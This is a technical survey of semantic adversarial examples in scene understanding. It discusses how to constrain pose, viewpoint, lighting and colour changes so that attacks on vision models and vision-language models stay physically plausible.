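# Physically plausible constraints on semantic adversarial examples in scene understanding

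## Semantic adversarial examples and what makes a scene change plausible

Scene understanding is the branch of computer vision in which a model works out what a scene contains from images. It covers classification (naming the main object), detection (drawing a box around each object), segmentation (giving every pixel a category), road mapping, captioning and question answering. A semantic adversarial example is a scene in which someone has changed meaningful properties, such as the angle of a car, the height of the sun or the wetness of a road, so that a model errs. The correct answer stays the same, and a person still reads the scene correctly.

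Anyone searching for such scenes has to decide which changes to allow. Without limits the search is trivial, because both models and people fail when the lights are off or the camera is inside a wall. Limits that are too tight hide failures that a self-driving car would encounter in an ordinary winter. Researchers usually require changes to be "plausible", but they have used the word to mean quite different things, and a limit that suits one meaning can be useless for another.

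### What a pixel norm leaves out

The older and far more common kind of adversarial example involves no scene at all. It starts from an image x and adds a perturbation δ, a small change to the pixel values. Li, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Robustness and Safety of 2D and 3D Deep Learning*, date the standard definition to 2013. The task is to find the smallest perturbation that changes the output of the model F:

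minimise ‖δ‖ₚ subject to F(x + δ) ≠ F(x)

The norm ‖δ‖ₚ is a single number for the size of the change. With p = ∞ it is the largest change to any one pixel value, with p = 2 it is the ordinary Euclidean length, and with p = 0 it counts the pixels that changed. Work on defences usually turns the problem round. It fixes a maximum size ε and looks for the perturbation that does the most damage within it, where the loss L scores how wrong the model is against the true label y:

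maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ < ε

The bound is a poor proxy for human perception. It is meant to keep changes too small for anyone to see, so that the correct label should stay the same. But shifting a whole image by one pixel is a subtle change to a person and a large one in any of these norms, as Gilmer, Adams and colleagues pointed out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). A small-norm change can also alter what people see, and *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of one that erases an important edge. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) turned this into an attack. It found images whose true label had changed inside the norm ball where the best classifiers were proven to keep the same output, so that output was wrong.

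Much of the pixel norm's popularity comes from habit. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms, half of them because earlier papers had. It also tested how people perceive small image changes and concluded against both pixel norms and several replacements, including structural similarity and distances measured inside a neural network.

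A more basic problem for scenes is that a norm compares two arrays of numbers without reference to objects, light or a camera. In *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017) tested whether pixel attacks happen to match physical changes. They took perturbations that fooled AlexNet, an early image classifier, on rendered 3D objects, and searched for changes to surface shape, lighting and material that would render into the same picture. The wrong label survived in only 8 of 233 images, and the true label nearly always returned. The renderer was imperfect, and a better optimiser might have found more matches. Still, the only physical change that fits a pixel attack is repainting every point on the surface separately. A norm bound therefore admits images that no ordinary scene would produce, while excluding an image of the same car turned by ten degrees.

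### Searching over scenes

The remedy is to move the search from the image to the things that produce the image. Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*, describe a scene by a vector θ of scene parameters: the pose, colour and texture of objects, the camera's viewpoint, lighting, time of day, weather, background. A renderer R turns θ into an image. It may be a graphics engine, a simulator or a real camera. The model F then turns the image into an output. A semantic adversarial example comes from a small change π to the scene parameters:

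minimise ν(π) subject to F(R(θ + π)) ≠ F(R(θ))

Here ν is a norm on scene parameters. The form is the same as for pixels, so Jain and colleagues could reuse standard pixel attacks, passing the gradient back through the renderer by the chain rule. But degrees, metres and weather do not share a unit, so it is unclear what ν should measure. The plus sign also needs interpretation for changes such as adding fog.

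The condition on the right also needs care. It registers that the output changed, which amounts to an error only if the model was right to begin with and the correct answer stayed where it was. Write g(θ) for the correct answer to scene θ, and C(θ) for the feasible set, all the scene changes that the constraints allow from that starting point. The search then becomes a hunt for the worst loss inside the feasible set:

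maximise L(F(R(θ + π)), g(θ + π)) over all π in C(θ)

The pixel attack is a special case in which θ is the image, R leaves it unchanged and C is a norm ball. In general, C can have any shape and can differ between scenes. For example, a car in the middle lane can move further sideways than a car at the kerb before leaving the road.

In this formulation, the result depends mainly on C, the feasible set. Enlarging C can never reduce the worst loss, because every change that was available before is still available. An attack success rate reported without its feasible set therefore means very little. Published results can be checked the same way: if a study loosens its limits on pose and the attack gets weaker, the optimiser probably missed the worst case. Gilmer and colleagues call it "hardness inversion" when a model looks more robust against a strictly more powerful attacker, and they treat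 it as a sign that the search got stuck. A failed search also doesn't rule out model errors within C, since these searches only approximate the maximum.

Researchers have studied some parts of θ much more than others. *RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveys attacks that pass gradients through a renderer and counts 15 works on texture, 7 on geometry, 5 on pose, 2 on illumination and 1 on sensors. It lists the physical plausibility of such attacks as a topic for future work.

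### Four requirements behind one word

Early definitions differed on how realistic a change had to be. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (2018) allowed any transformation of an image that preserved its meaning, even one that turned the sky green. Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, gave priority to changes that might arise naturally where the model is used. A later line of research ties the constraint to language. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) generates examples that must fit a written description, and identifies as an open problem how to generate 3D examples that are also consistent with the physical world.

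A scene change can be judged against four separate requirements. Physical possibility means that the scene could exist, so, for example, solid objects do not overlap and shadows match the light source. Likelihood is how often such a scene occurs in the world. Label preservation means that the answer used for scoring is correct for the changed scene. Reach means that a given actor could produce the scene with the access, money and time they have.

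Placing objects at random by computer shows the difference between a possible scene and a likely one. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in their paper on *Scenic*, a programming language for describing scenes, consider 12 cars placed uniformly at random over all configurations. Some of the resulting scenes are merely unrealistic, with cars facing sideways or backwards on the road, while others are impossible because cars intersect.

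A parked car can be turned on its roof, but only some parameter values place it validly in the scene. If the 3D model pivots at road level, rolling the car 180 degrees about its long axis puts it below the road surface, so it must also be raised by its own height. Whether the scene is possible therefore depends on roll and height together, and separate ranges for each would not capture this. An overturned car is also rare, but its likelihood depends on the whole scene and not just on the car's angle. It is much less surprising near broken glass and an ambulance than in a quiet row of parked vehicles.

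The correct label is still "car", so a classifier that outputs "boat" is wrong. A captioning model can correctly omit the word "parked", but including it would be questionable. Finally, most attackers would find the scene hard to arrange, at least without equipment and without being seen.

Gilmer and colleagues use the example of a stop sign lying flat on the ground to argue that an attacker has easier options than a carefully computed perturbation. Knocking over a sign takes no knowledge of machine learning, and wind can do it too. The change is possible, it happens, and almost anyone could cause it. However, the correct label becomes uncertain, because a detector that reports no stop sign facing the road may be right about the sign even though the car should still stop.

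Likely scene changes and those an attacker could make are all possible, but neither group contains the other. Heavy snow is likely in many places, but no attacker can produce it. Any car owner could wrap their car in a strange printed pattern, but almost no cars on the road have one. Limits based on weather records or traffic data are therefore of little use to a security team trying to predict what an adversary might do.

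Software security researchers have already separated such demands. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, a paper on malware that evades a classifier, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) asked anyone designing an attack to specify four things in advance: the transformations available to the attacker, the semantics that must survive, plausibility, and robustness to preprocessing such as image compression. The first corresponds to reach and the second to label preservation. Their "plausibility" means that a human inspector would take the altered object for a genuine one. This is narrower than likelihood, since a scene that never happens can still pass that inspection.

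### The purpose decides which requirements apply

To estimate how often a car's vision will fail in ordinary use, a manufacturer needs to know how likely each scene is, because a failure that occurs once in a billion scenes calls for a different response from one that occurs every wet evening. Rare scenes are still worth testing. Fremont and colleagues note that testers can generate as many instances of a rare condition as they like once they can describe it. This is useful for accidents, which are too rare and too dangerous to collect by waiting for them to happen. The sensible procedure is to test the rare condition thoroughly and then weight the result by how often it occurs.

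Even a likely error may be harmless. Dreossi and colleagues studied a simulated emergency braking system that used the image classifier Inception-v3 to detect obstacles. They varied the other vehicle's distance, its sideways position and the brightness of the image. Some of the misclassified vehicles were too far away to matter, but one was close, slightly on the wrong side of the road, and could have led the system to violate its safe distance. Severity is separate from plausibility in any of its senses, so a tester who ranks failures will want to assess both.

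In security testing, the attacker picks the scene, so how often it occurs naturally no longer matters. The main consideration is whether the attacker can bring it about. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by how much freedom they have. The most restricted must make undetectable changes. Others must, depending on the category, preserve the content of a given image, produce anything that looks unsuspicious, or produce anything that carries a certain payload. The least restricted can produce anything. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling real case in which the attacker needed the change to be undetectable. Semantic adversarial examples don't meet that condition, because changes such as a wet road are visible.

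Some studies claim both purposes. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, search for shadows and road surfaces that mislead a model that maps the road from a car's cameras. They assume an attacker who knows the model's internals and could reproduce the discovered condition on a real road, which is a claim about reach. They also say the threat lies in naturally occurring configurations, which is a claim about likelihood. The two claims need separate evidence. Re-creating a pattern by hand, as they did on a closed road, supports the claim about reach but does not show how often such a pattern occurs naturally.

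Label preservation applies whatever the examples are used for. If the correct answer changes and the scorer doesn't notice, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. This does more harm when developers train on the examples they find, as Jain and colleagues did, because the next model is then trained on wrong answers. For training, label preservation may be the only one of the four that is strictly necessary, since a model can still learn something from an odd scene with a correct label.

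### Label preservation when the answer is a map or a caption

When the output is a single class label, showing the image to people is a fairly easy way to check that the correct answer hasn't changed. Jain and colleagues did this, and their participants named the object correctly 98% of the time. Richer outputs are harder to check because the correct answer depends on more of θ.

The extreme case appears in *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (2021), which treats a full description of the scene as equivalent to its label. Taken literally, this would rule out semantic adversarial examples, since every change to the scene would change the label. In practice, a task depends on only part of the scene parameters θ. To score a model correctly, one can either restrict the search to changes π that preserve the correct answer, so that g(θ + π) = g(θ), or allow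 the answer to change and recompute it from the changed parameters.

In detection and segmentation, changing a scene usually changes the correct labels. If a car moves half a metre, its bounding box and thousands of pixel labels change too, and a graphics engine can generate both from the car's new position. Jain and colleagues instead kept the original boxes as the correct answer. They had chosen their step sizes for realism, after three people independently inspected the images, and report as an added benefit that the original boxes were still usable. A study that allows larger movements cannot rely on this and has to recompute the boxes.

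Wang and colleagues attack a model that outputs lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings as lines seen from above. An unconstrained image generator may turn a two-lane road into a one-lane road, and the model would then be marked wrong for correctly drawing one lane. To prevent this, they condition the generator on the true layout, so that shadows and surfaces vary while the lines stay in place. Changes that hide the lines remain a problem. Under deep snow the lane dividers still exist, so a map without them is false, but no person could draw them from the image either. The limits on allowed changes therefore have to specify whether the correct map includes hidden lines or only visible ones.

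In question answering, the parameters an attack may change depend on the question. Zeng and colleagues attacked a model that answers questions about simple coloured shapes, and their search often succeeded mainly by changing the colour of the object being asked about. If the question concerns colour, that change could make the original answer wrong. Their inspection suggested that a heavy penalty on visible change had kept the original answers correct. It is safer to fix whatever the question is about, which means the same scene has a different feasible set for each question.

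Captions are the hardest case. Many captions are correct for one image, so a changed output is not evidence of error. A caption also contains several statements, and a change of lighting can make "a sunny street" false while "two cars at a crossing" stays true. The scorer has to check each statement separately against the changed scene, including statements absent from the original caption. *Position* (2025), a paper on attacks against language models, argues that security problems become harder to define when a model has no single well-defined task. The same holds for vision-language models, which take images and text together and describe whatever a user asks about.

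### Four ways to impose a constraint

Once the requirements are settled, the search has to respect them, and researchers have used four mechanisms.

A hard range gives parameters fixed bounds, and the search moves any value outside them back to the nearest permitted one. A penalty instead adds a term to the objective that counts against unwanted changes. Zeng and colleagues use the squared change in the rendered image, multiplied by a weight λ, so an unlikely or conspicuous change is still allowed if it harms the model's performance enough to outweigh the penalty. A generator trained on real images limits the search to the kinds of images it has learned to produce. Rejection draws scenes at random and discards every one that breaks a stated rule.

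These mechanisms suit different requirements. Ranges work well for reach, such as how far somebody could move a lamp or turn an object. A trained generator comes closest to capturing likelihood, though only in the loose sense that its training data contained similar scenes, and it does not guarantee that a scene is physically possible. Rejection can enforce rules about combinations that separate ranges cannot express, such as that no two cars overlap, but it wastes samples. Fremont and colleagues needed at most several hundred attempts per valid scene in their experiments, but the procedure never stops if a rule has no chance of being satisfied. Their language also has soft rules, which hold with at least a stated probability, so a tester can keep most cars facing the right way and still include an occasional one that does not.

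Studies often combine mechanisms, one for each requirement. Wang and colleagues start from a real scene and search inside a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. This keeps the result close to real driving footage. They hold the road layout fixed so that the label stays correct. An extra term in the objective compares the edit with a text description, favouring changes that an attacker could influence, such as a wet road, over warped buildings.

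## Setting limits on object pose and camera viewpoint

Six numbers specify a rigid object's pose relative to the camera, which makes pose the simplest scene change to describe. Three are angles. Yaw turns the object about its vertical axis, as when a car changes direction, pitch lifts or lowers its nose, and roll leans it to one side. The other three are translations sideways, up or down, and towards or away from the camera. Some studies replace the last with a scale factor, since an object at twice the distance looks half as large.

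An image does not show whether the object or the camera moved. Against a blank background, a drone's view of a car from directly above gives the model nearly the same pixels as a level camera's view of a car standing on its nose. The first scene is routine, but the second requires a crash. A range for pitch therefore has to specify whether it applies to the object or the camera. Gravity and the ground limit the object's pose, while the limits on the camera's viewpoint depend on what the camera is attached to.

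### What holds the object and the camera in place

On a flat road, a car's wheels fix its pitch, roll and height, so only its yaw and its two coordinates on the road can vary. Slopes add a few degrees of tilt. A pitch limit of 20 degrees corresponds to a gradient of 36%, steeper than almost any street. An overturned car is also physically possible, but it comes to rest on its side or roof, not at most angles in between. A single range wide enough to include the roof would also include every angle at which the car would have to balance. It is safer to list the resting poses and give each one its own small range.

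Chairs have more of these clusters. A chair can stand, lie on its back or hang upside down from the edge of a table, and a person carrying it can hold it at any angle. The physical limit on a chair's tilt is therefore a joint constraint, because it depends on whether anybody is holding the chair.

A thrown ball needs no support, and its rotation barely changes the image, so limiting its angles would serve no purpose. Its position does need limits, because a football six metres up is plausible in a stadium but not in a living room.

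A camera at height h above flat ground looks down at an angle of arctan(h/d) on a ground point at distance d. For a camera 1.5 metres up, that angle is about 4 degrees at 20 metres, 17 degrees at 5 metres and 37 degrees at 2 metres. Mounting height therefore ties pitch to distance. Setting separate ranges for the two would allow impossible views, such as a dashboard camera looking steeply down on the roof of a car far ahead. Drones and hand-held phones have much looser limits. None of the studies below derives its viewpoints from a mounting height, although a tester can easily measure it for a vehicle or security camera.

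The definition of a semantic adversarial example also requires that a person still reads the scene correctly. Some views fail this requirement even though the object is still there, such as a street sign seen exactly edge-on, which looks like a thin line. The evidence suggests that unusual angles don't generally cause this problem. For *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rendered 51 everyday objects upright and in random 3D rotations, and asked 24 people to pick the right name out of two. With unlimited time, people were right on 98.9% of the rotated objects, taking two seconds on average. When the image appeared for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, accuracy fell much more on rotated objects than on upright ones.

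Ollikka and colleagues asked people to choose between two names, which is easier than naming an object unprompted, and left out objects without a clear upright pose, such as pens. Even so, their result means that a limit based only on human recognition would allow nearly every rotation of a well-lit object of decent size. A narrower range needs another reason, such as gravity, the camera mount or the short time a driver has to look.

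### How much of the pose space is plausible

The best-known result on pose comes from *Strike (with) a Pose*, in which Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested Inception-v3, a classifier from 2015, on rendered 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic scenes, 20 of them vehicles. They drew yaw, pitch and roll uniformly from the full circle, and positions uniformly from those that kept the object's centre inside the camera's frame. For the median object, the classifier was right on 3.09% of the images, so it failed on about 97% of the pose space.

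A car on a road could occupy about 1.2% of that space, assuming a level camera, free yaw, and generous limits of 20 degrees of pitch and 10 degrees of roll in either direction. The share of random angles within these limits is 40/360 × 20/360, or 0.6%, which doubles because every orientation corresponds to two different sets of angles. Cameras on bridges and drones add more views, but even a camera that could fly anywhere above the road, at any tilt, would miss half of the space, because the other half consists of views from below the road.

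The classifier did well on ordinary poses. When Alcorn and colleagues rendered each object upright at twelve yaw angles and three distances, Inception-v3 was right 83% of the time, compared with 77% on the standard ImageNet photographs. The 83% is somewhat inflated because they had chosen the 30 objects partly for being easy to classify. Still, it shows that the 97% comes mainly from tilted objects and unusual distances, and most of those tilts hardly ever occur for vehicles.

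Unusual poses do sometimes occur. Alcorn and colleagues collected 150 misclassified photographs from the internet and posed their 3D models to match. The classifier also misclassified 98.3% of the renders that matched photographs with unusual poses. These poses are physically possible, so the only objection to them is that they are unlikely. That matters when estimating an everyday failure rate, but not when testing how a car's vision system handles an overturned bus.

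The right limits also differ between the 30 objects, because they include an umbrella and a pair of jeans as well as buses. Alcorn and colleagues tested YOLOv3, an object detector trained on different photographs, on poses that had fooled Inception-v3. It recognised the umbrella 67% of the time, a bald eagle 44% of the time and the school bus 0.3% of the time. People photograph umbrellas and birds from all sorts of angles, so the detector had probably seen many of these poses in training. If so, models tend to fail on the poses that limits based on likelihood would exclude.

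Tight limits do not remove the problem entirely. Alcorn and colleagues started from poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly, changed one parameter at a time, and recorded the smallest change that caused an error. This was typically 10 degrees for yaw, 8 for pitch and 9 for roll. Many of the starting poses were unusual, so the classifier may be less sensitive to small rotations of an upright car.

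Training on the bad poses cut the error of AlexNet, an older classifier, from 99.7% to 6.7% on the 3D models used in training, but only from 99.8% to 89.2% on seven objects it had not seen. AlexNet had apparently memorised how particular 3D models look when tilted and learned little about tilting in general. Using a wider feasible set in training therefore does not remove the need for a wider variety of objects.

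The 97% failure rate found by Alcorn's team no longer represents modern models. Ollikka and colleagues report that a version of EfficientNet published in 2020 failed on 14.5% of random poses. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the objects differed and Alcorn's team also varied distance and position.

### ViewFool: searching for a region of bad viewpoints

Alcorn's team needed a finished 3D model of every object. *ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) instead trains a neural radiance field, a network that learns an object's shape and colours from about 100 images and can then render it from new viewpoints. The object stays still while the camera moves, and six parameters v set the camera's rotation and translation.

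The unusual feature is that ViewFool does not look for one bad viewpoint. It looks for a probability distribution p over viewpoints such that most draws from it fool the model:

maximise E[L(F(R(v)), y)] + λ·H(p) over distributions p(v)

The first term is the average loss of the classifier F on images rendered from viewpoints drawn from p. H is the entropy of p, which grows as the distribution spreads out, and λ sets the weight of the entropy term. With λ = 0, the optimal p puts all its probability on the single viewpoint with the highest loss.

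Dong and colleagues wanted a spread of viewpoints for several reasons. No one can place a real camera at exactly the computed position, so a viewpoint that works only if the camera is accurate to the nearest degree is useless in the physical world. The rendered object also differs slightly from the real one, and a single view may fool the model only because of a rendering flaw, which is unlikely to happen across a whole region. Spreading the viewpoints also helps the search escape poor local solutions, and the resulting viewpoints transfer better to other models. A region also shows more of where the model is weak than a single point does.

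A region of viewpoints also matters for plausibility. A passing camera has practically no chance of hitting one exact viewpoint, but its chance of landing in a patch tens of degrees wide could be estimated from data. Dong and colleagues did not estimate this probability, but their method produces the range of viewpoints needed to do so. With λ = 0.01, the standard deviation of yaw was 21.6 degrees, compared with 4.6 degrees without the entropy term.

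ResNet-50, a standard classifier, misclassified 19% of ordinary views of 100 synthetic objects. The error rate rose to 54% for random viewpoints within the allowed ranges, 89% for viewpoints drawn from the optimised distribution, and 98% for the viewpoint at the centre of that distribution. Rendering the original 3D models from that central viewpoint, instead of their learned copies, still gave an error rate of 91%, so most of these errors come from the viewpoint and not from the neural rendering.

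They also shrank the ranges, this time varying only the angles. Cutting each of the three angular ranges to a quarter, which leaves 1/64 of the original volume, reduced success at the centre from 96% to 79%. Limiting the camera to yaw alone gave 77%. ResNet-50's weak spots were evidently spread throughout the space, so a moderately tighter range did not remove them.

For the physical test, the team photographed eight real objects, computed an adversarial viewpoint for each, and filmed a short video around it. ResNet-50 misclassified 81% to 100% of the frames for seven of the objects, including a keyboard, a pineapple and a school bus. It correctly classified every frame of the eighth, an orange, because an orange looks much the same from every side.

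ImageNet-V, a test set drawn from the same distributions, contains 10,000 images of the 100 objects from adversarial viewpoints on a white background. Most of the 40 classifiers that Dong and colleagues tested scored between 70% and 80% on ordinary views, and none reached 50% on ImageNet-V. Training against pixel attacks did not help much, which is further evidence that pixel norms don't measure how much a scene has changed.

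### AdvDreamer: from a single photograph

Both methods need a lot of information about the object, but AdvDreamer, a method for testing vision-language models, needs only one photograph (Ruan, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *AdvDreamer Unveils*). It cuts out the main object and fills in the background behind it. A reconstruction network, TripoSR, estimates the object's full 3D shape from that single view, and AdvDreamer rotates, shifts and resizes the result. An image generator, AnyDoor, then puts the object back into the scene, adding shadows and handling occlusion.

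The scene parameters Θ are yaw, pitch, roll, two shifts and a scale factor. Each one has a minimum and a maximum, and the search must stay between them. Clipping would do this, but it piles candidates up at the boundary. Ruan and colleagues instead use a smooth mapping, which ViewFool had used before them:

Θ = A·tanh(z) + B

Here B is the midpoint of the allowed range, A is half its width, and z can be any number. Because tanh lies strictly between −1 and 1, Θ stays within its range whatever z the search tries. If pitch can range from 160 to 200 degrees, for example, then B = 180 and A = 20, so z = 0 gives 180 degrees, z = 1 gives 195.2 and z = 3 gives 199.9.

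The mapping limits each parameter separately, so it cannot express a joint constraint. It also places yaws of 1 and 359 degrees, which are almost the same pose, at opposite ends of the z axis, so a search that reaches one end cannot step across to the other. Alcorn and colleagues avoided this discontinuity in their gradient search by representing each angle by its sine and cosine.

Because the pipeline contains several large networks, including a diffusion model, gradients through it are unreliable. AdvDreamer therefore uses CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which needs only scores. It keeps a Gaussian distribution over z with a mean and a 6×6 covariance matrix, and repeats the following steps:

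1. Draw a batch of candidates from the Gaussian, convert each to scene parameters and generate its image.
2. Score how badly each image misleads the model. The score is high when the image's match to the true label, such as "a photo of a minivan", is weak compared with its match to other labels.
3. Keep the ten most misleading candidates, and from these the five that look most natural.
4. Move the mean to the average of those five, and stretch the covariance in the directions that led to them.

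The covariance matrix lets the search capture dependencies between parameters, such as a certain yaw that works only with a small scale. Ruan and colleagues found that it settled after about 15 rounds.

In step 3, a separate network judges naturalness by scoring visual realism and physical plausibility from 0 to 4. It was trained on 100,000 randomly transformed images rated by GPT-4o, with obvious mistakes corrected manually. The rating criteria include whether objects stand properly on something or float unnaturally, and whether light and shadow are right. This catches problems that the ranges miss, such as a car that is within its limits for pitch and vertical shift but hovers above the road. But a thrown ball is also unsupported, so its score depends on whether the rater counts that as unnatural floating.

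According to the supplement to *Advdreamer Unveils* (2025), the network's scores on 175 test images fell within one point of the human score 68% of the time. Random choices on a five-point scale would do so between 40% and 60% of the time. The network is useful for filtering out obvious failures, but a high score doesn't prove that a scene is physically possible.

Ruan and colleagues measured the effect on OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, a model that matches images to text labels, using photographs from 30 ImageNet categories. Accuracy was:

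| Images shown to the model | Photographs | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Random transformations within the ranges | 62.6% | 89.9% |
| Average over the adversarial distribution | 54.0% | 86.0% |
| Centre of the adversarial distribution | 18.0% | 62.3% |

Random transformations already lower the score on photographs by 35 points, and drawing from the adversarial distribution lowers it by only another 9. But the unchanged photographs never went through reconstruction and compositing, so part of the 35-point drop may come from image damage rather than pose. Testing photographs with the objects reconstructed and put back in their original pose would settle this, but Ruan and colleagues do not report such a test. The drop is also much smaller on synthetic images under the same ranges, which suggests that something other than the angles matters.

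Image damage is also the reason for the naturalness network. Badly generated images tend to mislead the model, so a search that optimizes only for errors tends to select them. Ruan and colleagues found that such a search often produced distorted shapes and physically implausible scenes. Their side-by-side examples look cleaner with the network, but examples cannot show how much the network weakens the attack.

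To reproduce adversarial poses physically, Ruan and colleagues generated an adversarial image of each of 12 objects, then filmed the real object in the same pose. OpenCLIP correctly classified an ordinary photograph of every object but none of the generated images. Its accuracy on the 3,807 filmed frames was 51.3%.

About half of the effect thus disappeared when real objects were filmed. The average also hides large differences between objects, which the supplement to *Advdreamer Unveils* reports. OpenCLIP recognised the filmed shoe in every frame and the laptop in 99.5% of frames, but the fire truck, bin and water jug in 1% or less. The pose itself caused the errors on some objects, while the generated image probably caused them on others. TripoSR builds the object from an image of one side and invents the rest, so a large yaw turns invented surfaces towards the camera. ViewFool used 100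 photographs per object and lost far less of its effect in its own physical test, although that test used a different, older model. Ruan and colleagues attribute the loss in *Advdreamer Unveils* to differences between generated and real images and to camera movement. They did not film the objects in random poses for comparison, so it remains unclear how much more effective the searched poses were than any other unusual angle.

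### Where the published ranges come from

| Study | Rotation | Position and size | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcorn and colleagues | Full circle for all three angles | Centre anywhere in the frame, over 28 units of depth | Keeps the object in view |
| Dong and colleagues | Yaw ±180°, pitch ±30°, roll 20° to 160° | ±0.5 on two axes and ±1 on the third, with the camera starting 4 units away | People can recognise the object |
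| Ruan and colleagues | Yaw 0° to 360°, pitch 160° to 200°, roll 80° to 100° | Shifts of ±100, scale 0.5 to 1.5 | People can recognise the object |

Copying a row of this table without checking the axes would be unwise. In ViewFool, changing pitch while the other angles stay at their middle values rotates the picture in its own plane, which most photographers would call roll. The angle that ViewFool calls roll raises and lowers the camera. Its midpoint of 90 degrees appears to be a level view. If so, half of the range shows the object from below, which is normal for a traffic light but nearly impossible for a parked car.

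These limits are not explained by physics or data. Dong and colleagues and Ruan and colleagues both appeal to human recognition, but they give round values without deriving them from a test on people. Recognition doesn't explain AdvDreamer's range very well either, because people in the experiment by Ollikka and colleagues named objects correctly at far larger tilts. AdvDreamer's range of 20 degrees one way and 10 degrees the other looks more like a rule for things that stand on the ground, which is reasonable for the minivan and the mailbox. But AdvDreamer applies the same range to all 30 categories, including a ballpoint pen, a hatchet and a cleaver, which can lie or be held at any angle.

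The scale factor, which ranges from 0.5 to 1.5, raises a similar problem. At these limits, it can represent an object moving to twice its original distance or to two thirds of it. On flat ground, an object that comes closer also moves down in the image, but AdvDreamer varies scale and vertical shift independently. Some combinations therefore produce a giant car in the same spot or a small one in the air, and AdvDreamer relies only on the naturalness network to prevent them.

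The ranges are best described as convenient. That is acceptable for showing that a weakness exists, which was the purpose of both papers. But it is a poor basis for a failure rate, because the rate depends on how wide the ranges are, and nobody justified their limits. For many uses, better limits would not be hard to obtain. In driving, road design standards cap gradients, the camera's height is known, and datasets with 3D annotations record how other vehicles are oriented. For household objects, a tester could drop the 3D model in a physics simulator many times and record how it comes to rest.

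### Vision-language models and newer tools

Vision-language models still differed widely in their accuracy on unusual poses in 2024. In the two-name test by Ollikka and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7% on rotated objects, about the same as people, while versions of GPT-4 and Claude were significantly less accurate on rotated objects than on upright ones. The best pure image classifier scored 70.1%, although another classifier had already misclassified half of the rotated images.

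AdvDreamer's images were harder. When Ruan and colleagues used them to test GPT-4o on questions about pictures, its accuracy fell from 75.4% to 50.7%, although the search had targeted a different model. They also assembled 215 of the most difficult cases into a benchmark called MM3DTBench. GPT-4o ranked first of 13 models, choosing the right object from four options in 69% of cases and naming it without options in 47%. Claude 3 scored 36% and 24%. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and Gemini's result shows how quickly such a gap can close, so the figures are weak evidence about the models in use at the end of 2026.

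More recent work has mostly supplied better testing tools. *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that varies position, scale, orientation and context. *LychSim* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a simulator built on the game engine Unreal Engine 5 and used it to search for viewpoints where Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects, performs poorly. A learned Gaussian policy moves the camera within a sphere around the object, and its reward increases as the model's outline overlaps less with the true one. The simulator recomputes the true outline for each viewpoint, so it stays correct however far the camera moves.

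Ma and colleagues show examples of failures on common objects in simple rooms but give no failure rate. Their sphere of camera positions also ignores the floor and walls. Around a chair on the floor, half or nearly half of the sphere lies below floor level, and in a small room much of the rest may be behind a wall. The simulator contains the locations of the floor and walls, so a tester could exclude those camera positions before the search begins.

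## Setting limits on lighting and colour

Turning an object changes one part of the image, but changing the light affects almost every pixel, because every visible surface reflects it. The light's brightness, colour and direction also change together. As the sun sinks, shadows lengthen and the light grows dimmer and redder, so setting a separate range for each property would allow combinations that never occur. The simplest colour attacks edit the image without modelling a light source, so they don't account for these links.

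### Shifting colours without a light source

*Semantic Adversarial Examples*, the 2018 paper by Hosseini and Poovendran, describes each pixel by its hue (position on the colour wheel, from 0 to 1), saturation (colourfulness) and value (brightness). The attack adds one number to the hue of every pixel and another to the saturation, and leaves the value alone:

new hue = (hue + δₕ) mod 1

new saturation = saturation + δₛ, cut off at 0 and 1

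The attack can shift hue anywhere on the colour wheel. It tries up to 1,000 random pairs of hue and saturation shifts, starting with hue alone and allowing larger saturation changes as it goes on. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this cut the accuracy of VGG16, a standard classifier, from 93.6% to 5.7%. A network trained to withstand pixel attacks did little better, at 8.4%. Much of the damage comes from picking the worst of many tries, since a single random hue shift fooled VGG16 on only about 14% of images. Training on shifted images raised accuracy under attack to 69.1%.

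The colour shift usually preserves the label, because people recognise objects more by shape than by colour, but they do notice the change. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, asked 74 people to rate photographs from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Colour-shifted images averaged −1.06 and untouched ones 0.92.

The same shift also works on some vision-language models. In *Light as Deception*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied it to photographs and asked models questions about them. The accuracy of BLIP-2, a 2023 model, fell from 56.8% to 42.9%. Part of that drop may be a scoring error, because the shift changes the correct answer to questions about colour.

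### What a light can and cannot do

In each of the red, green and blue channels, a camera records the light reaching a matte surface multiplied by the fraction the surface reflects. Changing a lamp's colour therefore multiplies each channel by its own factor, and these three factors are the same for every matte surface lit only by that lamp.

A hue shift does not change colours the way lighting does. Suppose a car reflects 80% of red light and 10% each of green and blue, while the grass beside it reflects 60% of green and 10% each of red and blue. Shifting every hue by a third of the colour wheel turns the car green and the grass blue. A light would have to be eight times stronger in green to change the car this way, but six times weaker in green to change the grass, so no single light can do both. The road also reveals the edit, because a hue shift leaves grey surfaces grey, whereas coloured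 light tints them.

A hue shift applied to a single object is physically plausible as a change of paint. A tester could reasonably allow any hue for a car but not for the sky or a stop sign.
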